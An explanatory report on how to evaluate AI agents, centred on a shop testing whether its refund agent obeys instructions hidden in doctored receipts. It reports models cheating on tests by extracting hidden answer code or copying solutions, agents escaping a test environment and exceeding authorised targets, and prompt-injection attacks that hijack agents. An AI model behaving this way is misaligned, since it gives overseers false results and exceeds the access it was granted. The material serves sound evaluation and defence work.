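ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small turn-based games without instructions, so players must work out both the rules and the goal. The score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with humans. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published when OpenAI launched the model in September 2026, reports two headline scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The games were similar in kind and difficulty, and the large difference in scores came from the harness. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so that earlier discoveries remain available. Evaluators can also set how much a model reasons before it acts. With this set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter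 harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000.

ARC Prize regards both results as legitimate measures of different things. The Standard harness shows how models from different companies compare through the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the features its own developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* examines a widely repeated comparison, which The Next Web had itself printed, of Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%.

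Sol's low score was also partly due to the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after each action and dropped its oldest messages once the history grew long. When OpenAI changed both settings, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but its complaint seems fair if the aim is to predict what customers will get, because its products keep the reasoning.

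The shop would build another harness around whichever model it chose. Neither of Astra's scores would show how that model behaves with the shop's instructions, tools and customer records. The shop's harness might change the model's resistance to hidden instructions as much as the choice of harness changed Astra's skill at games.

### Faulty graders and cheating models

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. For each problem, a model is given a description of a bug and changes the code to fix it. The model passes if the new code passes tests that the model isn't shown. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious flaws in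 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One test requires a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

The faulty problems number about 82, or 16% of the whole benchmark. A model that solved every other problem but could not guess the missing details would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so faulty problems may have caused many of the remaining failures.

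OpenAI recommended that developers use another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after examining it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated review with a final human check found 200 of the benchmark's 731 public tasks (27.4%) to be broken, while a panel of engineers counted 249 (34.1%). Some of the faults made the grader reject correct work. The engineers also judged that on 9.4% of the tasks, the tests checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass.

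A grader's wrong passes and wrong fails may roughly cancel in an average, but they have different consequences for someone who relies on a safeguard. If the grader wrongly fails the refund agent, an engineer wastes an afternoon reviewing a sound transcript. If it wrongly passes the agent, the shop may not discover the mistake until after it has lost money.

A grader can also accept a working solution that the model got by forbidden means. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' recorded histories.

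METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, ran into a severe form of this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, at which the model succeeds half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had evaluated with the same type of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The estimate therefore depends on what the evaluators do with such attempts:

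| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It deserves credit for publishing all of them, since many readers would have accepted a single number without question. (OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says that it changed no conclusions as a result.)

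None of the three treatments measures the cheating. The standard rule gives a model that broke into the answer file the same mark as one that failed without cheating. A company that wants to know whether its agent stays within the access it has been given would need to count the break-ins separately.

### Contamination and Goodhart's law

Contamination occurs when a benchmark's questions or answers are in a model's training data. The model may then recall an answer it could not have worked out. Developers who train on large parts of the internet can easily contaminate the data by accident, because public benchmarks and discussions of them are posted there.

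OpenAI concluded from its audit of SWE-bench Verified that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The auditors had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to see what they had memorized. All three could reproduce either the original programmer's solution or exact details of the problem description for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a task's identification number. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.2, solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In one of them, its written reasoning included a detail from the software's later release notes.

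Scores can also lose their meaning without any leak. Goodhart's law is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. Suppose a score reflects both the ability a benchmark is meant to measure and something specific to that benchmark, such as familiarity with its question format. A developer who builds twenty versions of a model and keeps the one with the highest score selects for both. That version is probably better than average at the real task, but its score overstates the difference. When an industry repeats this for years on the same tasks, methods that happen to suit the benchmark survive. Bean and colleagues describe this gradual selection as effectively a form of contamination.

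The shop could do the same thing to its own test in a week. If its engineers rewrite the agent's instructions until the agent resists all of their 200 doctored receipts, the final result will mainly reflect that tuning. The international network calls tuning on the data used for the final results one of the most common and consequential mistakes. It suggests splitting the tasks into separate sets, with a handful to explore with, typically 70–80% to tune on, and 20–30% that nobody looks at until the final run.

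NIST's new evaluation programme, AITE, measures models on blind test data, which developers can't see in advance. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will begin with large models that handle both images and text.

Blind data make memorised answers much less of a worry, but they don't make the tasks a better measure of the intended property. They also prevent outsiders from checking the benchmark. Outsiders could find the faults in SWE-benchVerified because anyone can read its tasks and tests. With a secret benchmark, everyone else has to trust that the organisation holding it has checked the graders. Developers who enter many versions can still learn something from their scores, so the organisers would also have to limit entries or replace the data from time to time.

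### What benchmark developers and official guides recommend

People who build safety benchmarks know about these problems. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five of them between November 2025 and January 2026 for *Between Rigor and Reality*. The interviewers wanted to discuss how the meaning of concepts like "harm" shifts over time, and tried to avoid the topic of contamination. The developers brought it up anyway, along with Goodhart's law and saturation, the point at which the leading models all score too well for the benchmark to separate them. One developer estimates an expiry date for each dataset he publishes, and he is the only one who regularly updates his benchmark. The other four had not changed theirs since publication and had no plans to, mostly because they lacked time, money or any sign that people were using them.

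The five benchmark developers described their own safety evaluations, none of which relied on published benchmarks. Those in industry used red-teaming, records of real use and user feedback, because they had to make decisions about actual products. Five people, found largely through the interviewers' contacts, can't represent the field. But their testimony carries some weight, because one would expect benchmark developers to favor benchmarks.

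The official guides are narrower than a company might assume. The draft that NIST opened for comment in January, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (known as AI 800-2), follows an evaluation through three stages. Evaluators first define their objectives and select benchmarks to suit them, then implement and run the evaluation, and finally analyse and report the results. NIST calls the practices preliminary and their adoption voluntary, and accepts that such evaluations can't meet every objective. No final version seems to have appeared since comments closed on 31 March. (A separate NIST report, AI 800-3, deals with the statistics.)

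The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science based its practice document on this draft and drew three design principles from it: results should be comparable, test conditions should be as close to real use as is practical, and costs should stay under control. The Network asks evaluators to write down exactly what they mean to measure before choosing a benchmark, to read some of the test items themselves, and to check automated graders against human judgements.

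The network also lists what its document does not cover. The exclusions include:

- tests of safeguards and red-teaming, even automated tests of refusal;
- evaluations of agents that use tools or carry out long tasks;
- evaluations of propensity, meaning how likely a system is to behave in a certain way;
- assessments that need specialist knowledge, and studies of how much a model helps people with a task;
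- the building of new evaluations, and the interpretation of results.

A test of whether the refund agent obeys hidden instructions is a safeguard test that measures how likely an agent is to behave in a certain way. The shop would also have to build part of the test and interpret the result. It could usefully follow the network's advice on record-keeping and graders, but it could not cite the document as a method for testing its control.

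### What benchmarks are good for

Benchmarks are still useful. A ready-made benchmark costs far less than a custom test because somebody else has already written the tasks and the grader. NIST considers benchmarks particularly useful to organisations that are short of time, expertise or resources, and the shop is short of all three. Benchmarks also allow comparisons between vendors that the vendors' private tests do not. When the tasks are public, outsiders can check the work, as they did in the SWE-bench audits. A benchmark can also work well for years before it stops being useful. OpenAI says that SWE-bench Verified gave a strong signal of progress after its release in 2024.

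The shop can probably best use benchmark scores for screening. Suppose it runs eight candidate models on a public collection of hidden instructions. If three of them obey 30% of these attacks, the shop can drop those three without further expense. A bad score is more informative than a good one, because a good score may come from memorization or special training, while a bad score usually reflects a real weakness unless the harness or grader is broken.

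Benchmarks can also reveal when something that used to work no longer does. The shop could run the same collection after every change to the agent. If the score falls from 97% to 85% overnight, something has gone wrong, even if 97% was never the true rate of resistance. A steady score is less reassuring, since the system may have become worse in ways that the collection doesn't cover. The network recommends much the same role for automated evaluations, as a baseline or screening tool alongside regular human review.

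### Turning a benchmark into a control test

Some published percentages are closer to a control test than to a benchmark score. After its agents broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases when it ran without the live product's safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 0%. Each percentage measures how often one specific, recognisable failure occurred. To treat the 0% as evidence about a control, a reader would also need to know how many attempts OpenAI ran, what pass rule it had set, and which safeguards were on for Astra. Both figures also come from OpenAI's reporting on its own models.

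Suppose the shop has a public benchmark of 500 messages with hidden instructions, on which its chosen model scores 97%. The shop already has a specification with a named control and an expected behaviour. It first discards the messages unrelated to that control, such as those that try to make a model reveal a password the refund agent doesn't have. It then adds missing kinds of messages, such as doctored receipts in its own format that ask for $180 on a $20 order. Some of these should be new and stay private, so that neither the model's developer nor the shop's own engineers can tune the agent to them. The shop also adds honest requests, because the benchmark contains only attacks.

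Next, the shop replaces the benchmark's harness and grader with the agent and the scoring code from its specification. A benchmark's grader may check only for a suspicious phrase in the model's reply, which doesn't show what the agent requested. Someone should read a sample of both passing and failing transcripts to check that the new grader marks them correctly. The scoring rules also need to cover runs that crash and cases where the agent asks for the wrong amount and then corrects itself.

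The pass rule is the only part the shop cannot borrow from the benchmark at all. A score of 97% on the original benchmark means the model obeyed 15 of the 500 hidden instructions. Whether that is tolerable depends on how many doctored receipts the shop receives and how much each successful one costs it, and the benchmark's designers could not have known either.

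## How many trials a pass needs

In the shop's specification for hidden instructions, the agent passes if it makes at most *k* unjustified refund requests in *n* attempts. The shop has not yet chosen either number. It first has to decide what failure rate it can accept.

### Exposure

A failure rate is the number of failures divided by the exposure, which is the number of opportunities for a failure. For this control, an opportunity is a receipt with hidden instructions. Suppose the agent handles 50,000 refund requests a month, and 400 of them come with such a receipt. At a failure rate of 1%, the agent makes four unjustified requests a month on average. If each costs the shop $160 (a $180 refund where it owed $20), the shop loses $640 a month, which it may accept. A marketplace that receives 100,000 doctored receipts a month would lose $160,000 at the same rate, and might want a rate below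 1 in 10,000.

The shop could also divide its four failures by all 50,000 requests and report a rate of 0.008%. That figure is correct, but it would halve if the number of honest customers doubled, even though the control had not improved.

### A run without failures

Let *p* be the agent's true failure rate, the share of doctored receipts that would lead it to make an unjustified request over an unlimited number of trials. Let *n* be the number of trials actually run, and assume for now that the trials are independent and that the agent fails each with probability *p*. The probability of no failures is then (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

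After a clean run, the testers want to know how high *p* could still plausibly be. They usually take the value at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05 gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>. For large *n* this is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

| Trials, all clean | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
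|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

At 95% confidence, 300 clean trials support the claim that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, and about 30,000 support the claim that it is below 1 in 10,000. Here, 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than 5% of the time. The probability that this agent's rate is below 1% also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand, so it is not necessarily 95%.

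Medical researchers call the approximation the rule of three and use it for drug side effects. A shop that wants more confidence can replace the 0.05 with a smaller number. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* points out this option for small medical studies. At 99% confidence, a claim of "below 1%" requires 459 clean trials.

If the agent fails *x* times, the upper bound is the value of *p* at which *x* or fewer failures would happen 5% of the time. To find it, the testers solve Σ C(*n*, *i*) *p*<sup>*i*</sup>(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*−*i*</sup> = 0.05 for *p*, where the sum runs from *i* = 0 to *x* and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose which *i* of the *n* trials fail. Any statistics package can do this. Two failures in 300 trials is an observed rate of 0.67%, but the upper bound is about 2.1%. With two failures, the shop would need about 630 trials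 to support "below 1%".

### False passes and false alarms

A pass rule can let through an agent that fails too often (a false pass) or reject one that is good enough (a false alarm). Suppose the shop is choosing between two rules: no failures in 300 trials, or at most two in 630. An agent's chance of passing depends on its true failure rate:

| True failure rate | Passes "0 in 300" | Passes "at most 2 in 630" |
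|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 97% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 39% |
| 1% | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |

Both rules pass an agent with a 1% failure rate about one time in twenty. But if an agent fails only once in a thousand attempts, "0 in 300" rejects it about a quarter of the time, while "at most 2 in 630" rejects it about 3% of the time. The second rule gives the shop fewer false alarms, but it requires more than twice as many trials.

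Even if a failure might be a false alarm, rerunning the test until it passes invalidates the rule, because the 4.9% in the table applies to a single run. With up to ten runs of "0 in 300", an agent with a 1% failure rate has about a 40% chance of passing. A team that wants a second chance can plan for one in advance. For example, it could allow two runs and pass the agent if either run has no failures in 368 trials, which keeps the total probability of passing such an agent below 5%.

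Engineers can legitimately repair the agent after a failure and test it again on fresh receipts, because the repaired agent is a new system. But if they make ten small repairs and test after each one, they have nearly as many chances to pass by luck as if they had tested the unchanged agent ten times.

### Errors by the grader

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends that when a drug trial finds no adverse events, reviewers ask how thorough its detection methods were. The same question applies to the grader. In the shop's specification, code compares each payment call with the correct amount and should make few mistakes. Many evaluators instead ask a language model to judge the transcripts, and the model misses some failures and reports others that didn't happen.

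The judge's sensitivity, *s*, is the share of real failures that it flags. Its specificity, *c*, is the share of sound transcripts that it leaves alone. The rate at which it flags transcripts, *r*, combines real failures and false alarms:

*r* = *s* × *p* + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for the true failure rate gives *p* = (*r* + *c* − 1) / (*s* + *c* − 1). Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for language models used as judges. With a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99% and an observed failure rate of 2%, the true rate is 0.01/0.89, or about 1.1%. In 1,000 transcripts, the judge flags about ten real failures and ten false alarms, and misses about one real failure.

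The evaluators have to estimate *s* and *c* from transcripts that people have marked, which is hard when the failure is rare. If the shop has 20 transcripts of real failures and the judge catches 18, its estimated sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%. The shop can collect more failures by weakening a copy of the agent, though these may be easier to spot than natural ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when *s* + *c* − 1 is small, which happens when the judge is little better than guessing. It also notes that evaluators can reuse their estimates for another model only if the judge makes the same errors on that model's transcripts.

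A clean result can be nearly worthless if the judge misses most defects. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines judges of agents that handle live transactions and estimates their sensitivity, the share of real defects they catch, at about 20%. In its main batch, the judge reported no defects. The paper concludes that without human checks, this 0% puts no upper bound on the true defect rate. If human checks have established the judge's sensitivity, a bound is possible but loose. Suppose a judge with 20% sensitivity and no false alarms flags nothing in 300 trials. The rate at which it flags defects is then below 1%, and because it catches only one defect in five, the true rate is below 5%.

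### Repeated attempts by one customer

A customer who fails to trick the agent can try again. If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in *m* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*m*</sup>. At 1% per try, a customer has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and a 63% chance in a hundred. To keep the chance of success in ten tries below 1%, the shop needs a rate of about 0.1% per try, so it needs about 3,000 clean trials instead of 300.

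The independence assumption could make the formula's prediction too high or too low here. If the agent reliably ignores a particular receipt, sending it ten times works no better than sending it once. But a customer who changes the receipt after each refusal may do better than the formula predicts.

### Trials that resemble one another

The same assumption can fail in the shop's own test. Suppose the engineers write 30 templates for doctored receipts and make ten versions of each by changing names, dates and amounts. They have 300 trials, but an agent that resists one version of a template will probably resist the other nine. Those nine therefore add less information than nine new templates would.

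Statisticians describe the resemblance with a correlation, *ρ*, which is 0 if versions of a template are no more alike than other receipts, and 1 if all versions of a template give the same result. With *m* versions per template, *n* trials are equivalent to about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*) independent trials. If *ρ* is 0.5, the 300 trials are equivalent to 300 / 5.5, or about 55, and the upper bound after a clean run rises from 1% to about 5%. More versions would hardly help, because with 30 templates and this correlation the effective number cannot exceed 60. The shop would do much better to write more templates and use each fewer times.

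The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and the shop cannot check it using a run with no failures, because 300 identical results contain no variation from which to estimate a correlation. The shop could estimate the correlation from an earlier version of the agent that failed more often, or report the bound for several values of the correlation.

### Accuracy on the items and accuracy beyond them

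Whether the correlation matters depends on what the shop wants to know. If it cared only about those 30 templates, more runs of each would keep improving its estimate. NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on exactly the items in a benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the items that could have been in it.

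Benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy can have the same estimate but different uncertainty. Evaluators commonly average the scores and divide their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions to get a standard error. According to NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, this method gives valid intervals for generalized accuracy but unnecessarily wide ones for benchmark accuracy, which covers only the questions in the benchmark and so needs no allowance for how they were chosen. Two models can therefore differ significantly on a benchmark even when the evidence is too weak to say that they differ on similar questions in general.

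Keller and colleagues propose using generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer depend on the AI model's ability and the question's difficulty, and the analyst treats the difficulties as random draws from a wider population. They tried the approach on simulated data and on the results of 22 AI models on three benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). Its estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler methods, but with narrower intervals. The intervals are narrower because the approach makes more assumptions about the data, only some of which the analyst can check.

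Mixed models also separate the variation between questions from the variation between repeated answers to the same question. NIST gives an example with two BIG-Bench Hard tasks on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The questions differed more from one another in "Penguins in a Table", while repeated answers to the same question varied more in "Formal Fallacies". Additional trials are therefore better used on new questions for "Penguins in a Table", while repeating questions is more informative for "Formal Fallacies".

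For the shop, variation between templates produces the correlation *ρ*, so a mixed model could help estimate it. The method is probably less useful for a control that almost never fails, because the data would contain very few failures.

### Consistency across runs

Average accuracy also doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time. Suppose agent A always solves the same 60 tasks out of 100 and always fails the other 40, while agent B has a 60% chance of solving each task on each attempt. Both average 60% accuracy. Over five runs, agent A solves 60% of the tasks every time. Agent B solves about 99% of them at least once, but only 8% every time. The shop could send the 40 tasks agent A fails to its staff, but it wouldn't know which of agent B's tasks to send.

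Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this difference in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They used 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, which simulates customer service. They left out 24 other airline tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in them. Each agent attempted each task five times. If *q* is the share of those runs that succeed, the task's outcome consistency is (2*q* − 1)<sup>2</sup>. An agent scores 1 if it grants a refund in all five runs or in none, and 0.04 if it grants the refund in three. The final score is the average over all tasks.

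The researchers set the temperature to zero wherever the provider allowed it, but outcomes still varied from run to run. Consistency was low across the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. A broader reliability score, which also covers factors such as sensitivity to rewording an instruction, improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose steadily. On τ-bench, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund, as judged by a language model.

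Consistency is not a substitute for accuracy either. On Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, where the team publishes its results, one agent has an accuracy of 16.7% and an outcome consistency of 0.80, because it fails so predictably. Another has 50.3% and 0.55. (Consistency figures from the first version of the paper are out of date. Readers noticed that its formula gave a score of zero to every task on which the five runs did not all agree.)

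Some of the same researchers, in Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement for evaluations. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Five runs reveal an agent whose behavior often varies between runs, but they are too few to reliably reveal a rare failure. An agent with a 2% chance of failing a task passes all five runs about 90% of the time.

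Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan argue in *New Paper* that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy of 99.9% to 99.999%, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. This is their reply to the objection that consistency will stop mattering once agents are accurate enough. Such accuracy would also be hard to demonstrate. By the rule of three, 99.9% takes about 3,000 independent trials without a failure, and 99.999% takes about 300,000.

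The Princeton study excludes deliberate attacks, so its results are not evidence about hidden instructions. Predictable failures are also easier for attackers to exploit. If the agent always obeys the hidden instructions in one particular receipt, the shop's engineers can find and fix the fault, but a customer who finds it first can use it every time.

### The population behind the sample

In classical engineering, reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser and colleagues do not apply that definition to agents, partly because an agent has no fixed distribution of demands. It may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers did not list.

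Every bound calculated above applies only to the population from which the testers drew their trials. Suppose the shop's engineers run 30,000 receipts with white text, all independent, and the agent never fails. They can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 for receipts of that kind. But if 5% of the doctored receipts that customers send have the instructions inside a photograph, and the agent obeys half of those, it fails on at least 2.5% of the doctored receipts it receives. Another 30,000 white-text receipts would not reveal this. A random sample of the doctored receipts that customers sent last quarter probably would, provided the shop had recognised them as doctored. The resulting bound would still apply only to last quarter's receipts.

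## Why a laboratory result may not hold in production

Suppose the refund agent passes its test. In 630 attempts with doctored receipts it makes two unjustified requests, which the pass rule allows, and the payment tool gives the expected result in every case. The managers conclude that both controls will work once customers are using the agent. To get from the test to that conclusion, they need five premises:

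1. The system that the engineers tested is the one that customers use.
2. Real users and their inputs resemble those in the test.
3. Attackers try no harder than the testers did.
4. The model behaves the same when it does not appear to be in a test.
5. Nothing relevant changes afterwards.

These premises concern external validity, the degree to which a result holds outside the conditions that produced it. A doctor may learn little about treating an 80-year-old from even a flawless drug trial on people under 40. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of research by more than 100 experts, uses the term "evaluation gap" for the failure of pre-release test results to reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. The term covers several problems, some much easier for the shop to fix than others, so it helps to take the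 premises one at a time. If one of them is false, the control may still work, but the managers can no longer cite the test as evidence that it does.

### The system tested and the system in use

Evaluators usually reach a model through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to it. Most of the public instead uses a chat page, where the provider adds instructions, moderation and other features. Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, tested how much this difference matters for ChatGPT. They took 401 multiple-choice questions from BBQ, the bias benchmark, and SafetyBench, which covers seven categories of safety. They put each question to the chat page and to the API version of the same model, GPT-5.3 Instant, with and without web search, three times in each setup, which gave them 4,812 responses.

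| Share of correct answers | API | Chat page |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ, search off | 81.9% | 79.1% |
| BBQ, search on | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| SafetyBench, search off | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| SafetyBench, search on | 80.6% | 84.4% |

The API and the chat page scored only two to four percentage points apart, and on BBQ the gaps could be due to chance. On SafetyBench, the API did better than the chat page without search and worse with it. The search setting made more difference than the interface, since turning search on lowered the API's SafetyBench score by about eight points. Testing without search when customers have it switched on would therefore have been a bigger mistake than testing through the API instead of the chat page.

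API and chat answers to individual questions also differed, even when the average scores were similar. On SafetyBench without search, two API answers to the same question differed 4.3% of the time, two chat answers differed 8.2% of the time, and an API answer differed from a chat answer 10.3% of the time. Some of the difference between API and chat answers comes from the model's ordinary randomness, and the rest comes from the interface.

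Encarnación and colleagues also counted refusals and found only six among the 1,188 BBQ responses without search. These came from four questions, and the model didn't refuse any of them every time. They argue that a guardrail is "functionally useless as a safety mechanism" if a user can get past it by asking again. This seems too strong, because six refusals are very little evidence, and a safeguard that stops most attempts still reduces the damage from people who try once.

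The choice of surrounding software matters more when that software does more of the work. For *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 94 tasks from seven companies, such as choosing job applicants to interview or finding the cheapest parts that meet a specification. They gave the tasks to six models inside four commercial agent products, though not in every combination:

| Model | Claude Code | Cursor | GitHub Copilot | Codex |
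|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 64.41 | 61.85 | 61.31 | 53.45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.47 | not tested | 54.91 | 47.59 |

Opus 4.6 lost 11 points out of 100 when it moved from Claude Code to Codex. GPT-5.2 gained 15 when it moved from Claude Code to GitHub Copilot, where it also did better than in Codex, a product of its own developer. Lu and colleagues repeated only the best combination, in three runs, and put its margin of error at 1.83 points. If the other combinations vary about as much, chance can't explain gaps of this size. Opus 4.6 also acted as the judge on some of the tasks and may have favoured its own work, but it would have done that in all four products. (The gap between the two harnesses on ARC-AGI-3 was larger still.)

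A test with the safeguards switched off does not test the system that runs in production. Developers have good reason to run such tests, which help them learn what a model might do if every safeguard failed. For example, OpenAI found with safeguards off that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its target 48% of the time. That figure doesn't show how many of those attempts the live product's safeguards would have stopped.

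The shop can do more about this premise than about any of the others. It owns the agent, so it can test an exact copy, with the same model version, instructions and attachment reader, and change only what it must to keep real money from moving. A company that buys a finished agent from a vendor is worse off because it may see only results the vendor obtained through an API with its own settings.

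### Users and their inputs

An exact copy of the live system can still give misleading results if testers use it differently from the public. The clearest evidence is a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home feels ill and must decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that each scenario might point to. The researchers then randomly assigned 1,298 UK adults to four groups. Three groups worked through the scenarios with a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

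When the researchers gave the full scenario directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

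The transcripts show that the models' replies included a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, depending on the model, because people often left out symptoms that the written scenario included. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the first message gave only partial information, and in nine of those the person never added the rest. People also failed to pick out the good suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which about a third were right, and the participants' final lists were hardly more accurate. Small differences in wording could also change the advice. Two people described the symptoms of the same kind of bleeding around the brain in very similar messages, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

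Bean and colleagues also checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted these results. They took 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20% on the matching scenario. The researchers then replaced the participants with a language model that played the patient. The simulated patients performed better than real people, and their results were only weakly related to those of the real participants.

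All three models are now old, and a newer one might well prompt users for the symptoms they leave out, so the size of the gap in 2026 models is an open question. The participants were also acting out a scenario, and people who are really ill may describe their symptoms more fully, or less. Neither limitation justifies inferring how a model will perform with users from a test of the model alone. Finding out whether a newer model has closed the gap would require running the study again with people.

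For the refund agent, the main risk is wrongly refusing honest customers. The honest requests the engineers wrote for the test probably contain an order number, a legible receipt and a clear reason. A real customer may write "it broke again, same as last time" and attach a blurred photograph. An agent that wrongly refused almost nobody in the test could refuse many such customers, which would lead to complaints without preventing any fraud.

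### How hard attackers try

The engineers who write doctored receipts for the test want to find weaknesses, but they have a week and other work to do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, measured what extra effort can achieve. Its *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes tests of hijacking, which here means prompt injection that gets an agent to carry out a harmful task. The agents ran on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which at the time was among the best models at resisting such attacks.

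CAISI used AgentDojo, a public test framework from ETH Zurich that simulates four settings, including an office workspace and a bank. In each scenario, the agent works on a legitimate task for its user and encounters data that contains an attack. The framework's strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks aimed at this model, using some of the workspace tasks for development and only the remaining ones to measure success. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, though nobody had designed them for those settings.

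The model was the same when tested against the old and new attacks. A report that gave only the 11% would have been accurate about the old attacks, but a company that relied on it would have underestimated its risk by a factor of seven. CAISI also repeated a set of attacks with five different harmful aims 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% for one attempt to 80% for 25. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, at least one of the 25 would almost certainly have succeeded. Some attacks therefore must have failed on every attempt, so repetition helped attackers considerably, but less than that calculation predicts.

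These figures describe a model from late 2024. Newer models resist known attacks better, but none seems to be immune. About a year later, CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reported on a public contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. They succeeded at least once against every model, which is weak evidence of vulnerability given that they made about 19,000 attempts per model if they spread them evenly. The success rate differed sharply between models, and more capable models were not always more resistant.

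The shop's managers need to estimate the effort behind the best attack in circulation, which is harder to know than the effort of a typical customer. Most customers are not skilled attackers, and the engineers may well have tried harder than any of them will for $160. But customers can use attacks that other people developed. CAISI found families of attacks that worked across many scenarios and models, and attacks that beat a resistant model were especially likely to work on weaker ones. One skilled person could develop a receipt that works against another company's agent and post it online, and hundreds of the shop's customers could copy it in an afternoon.

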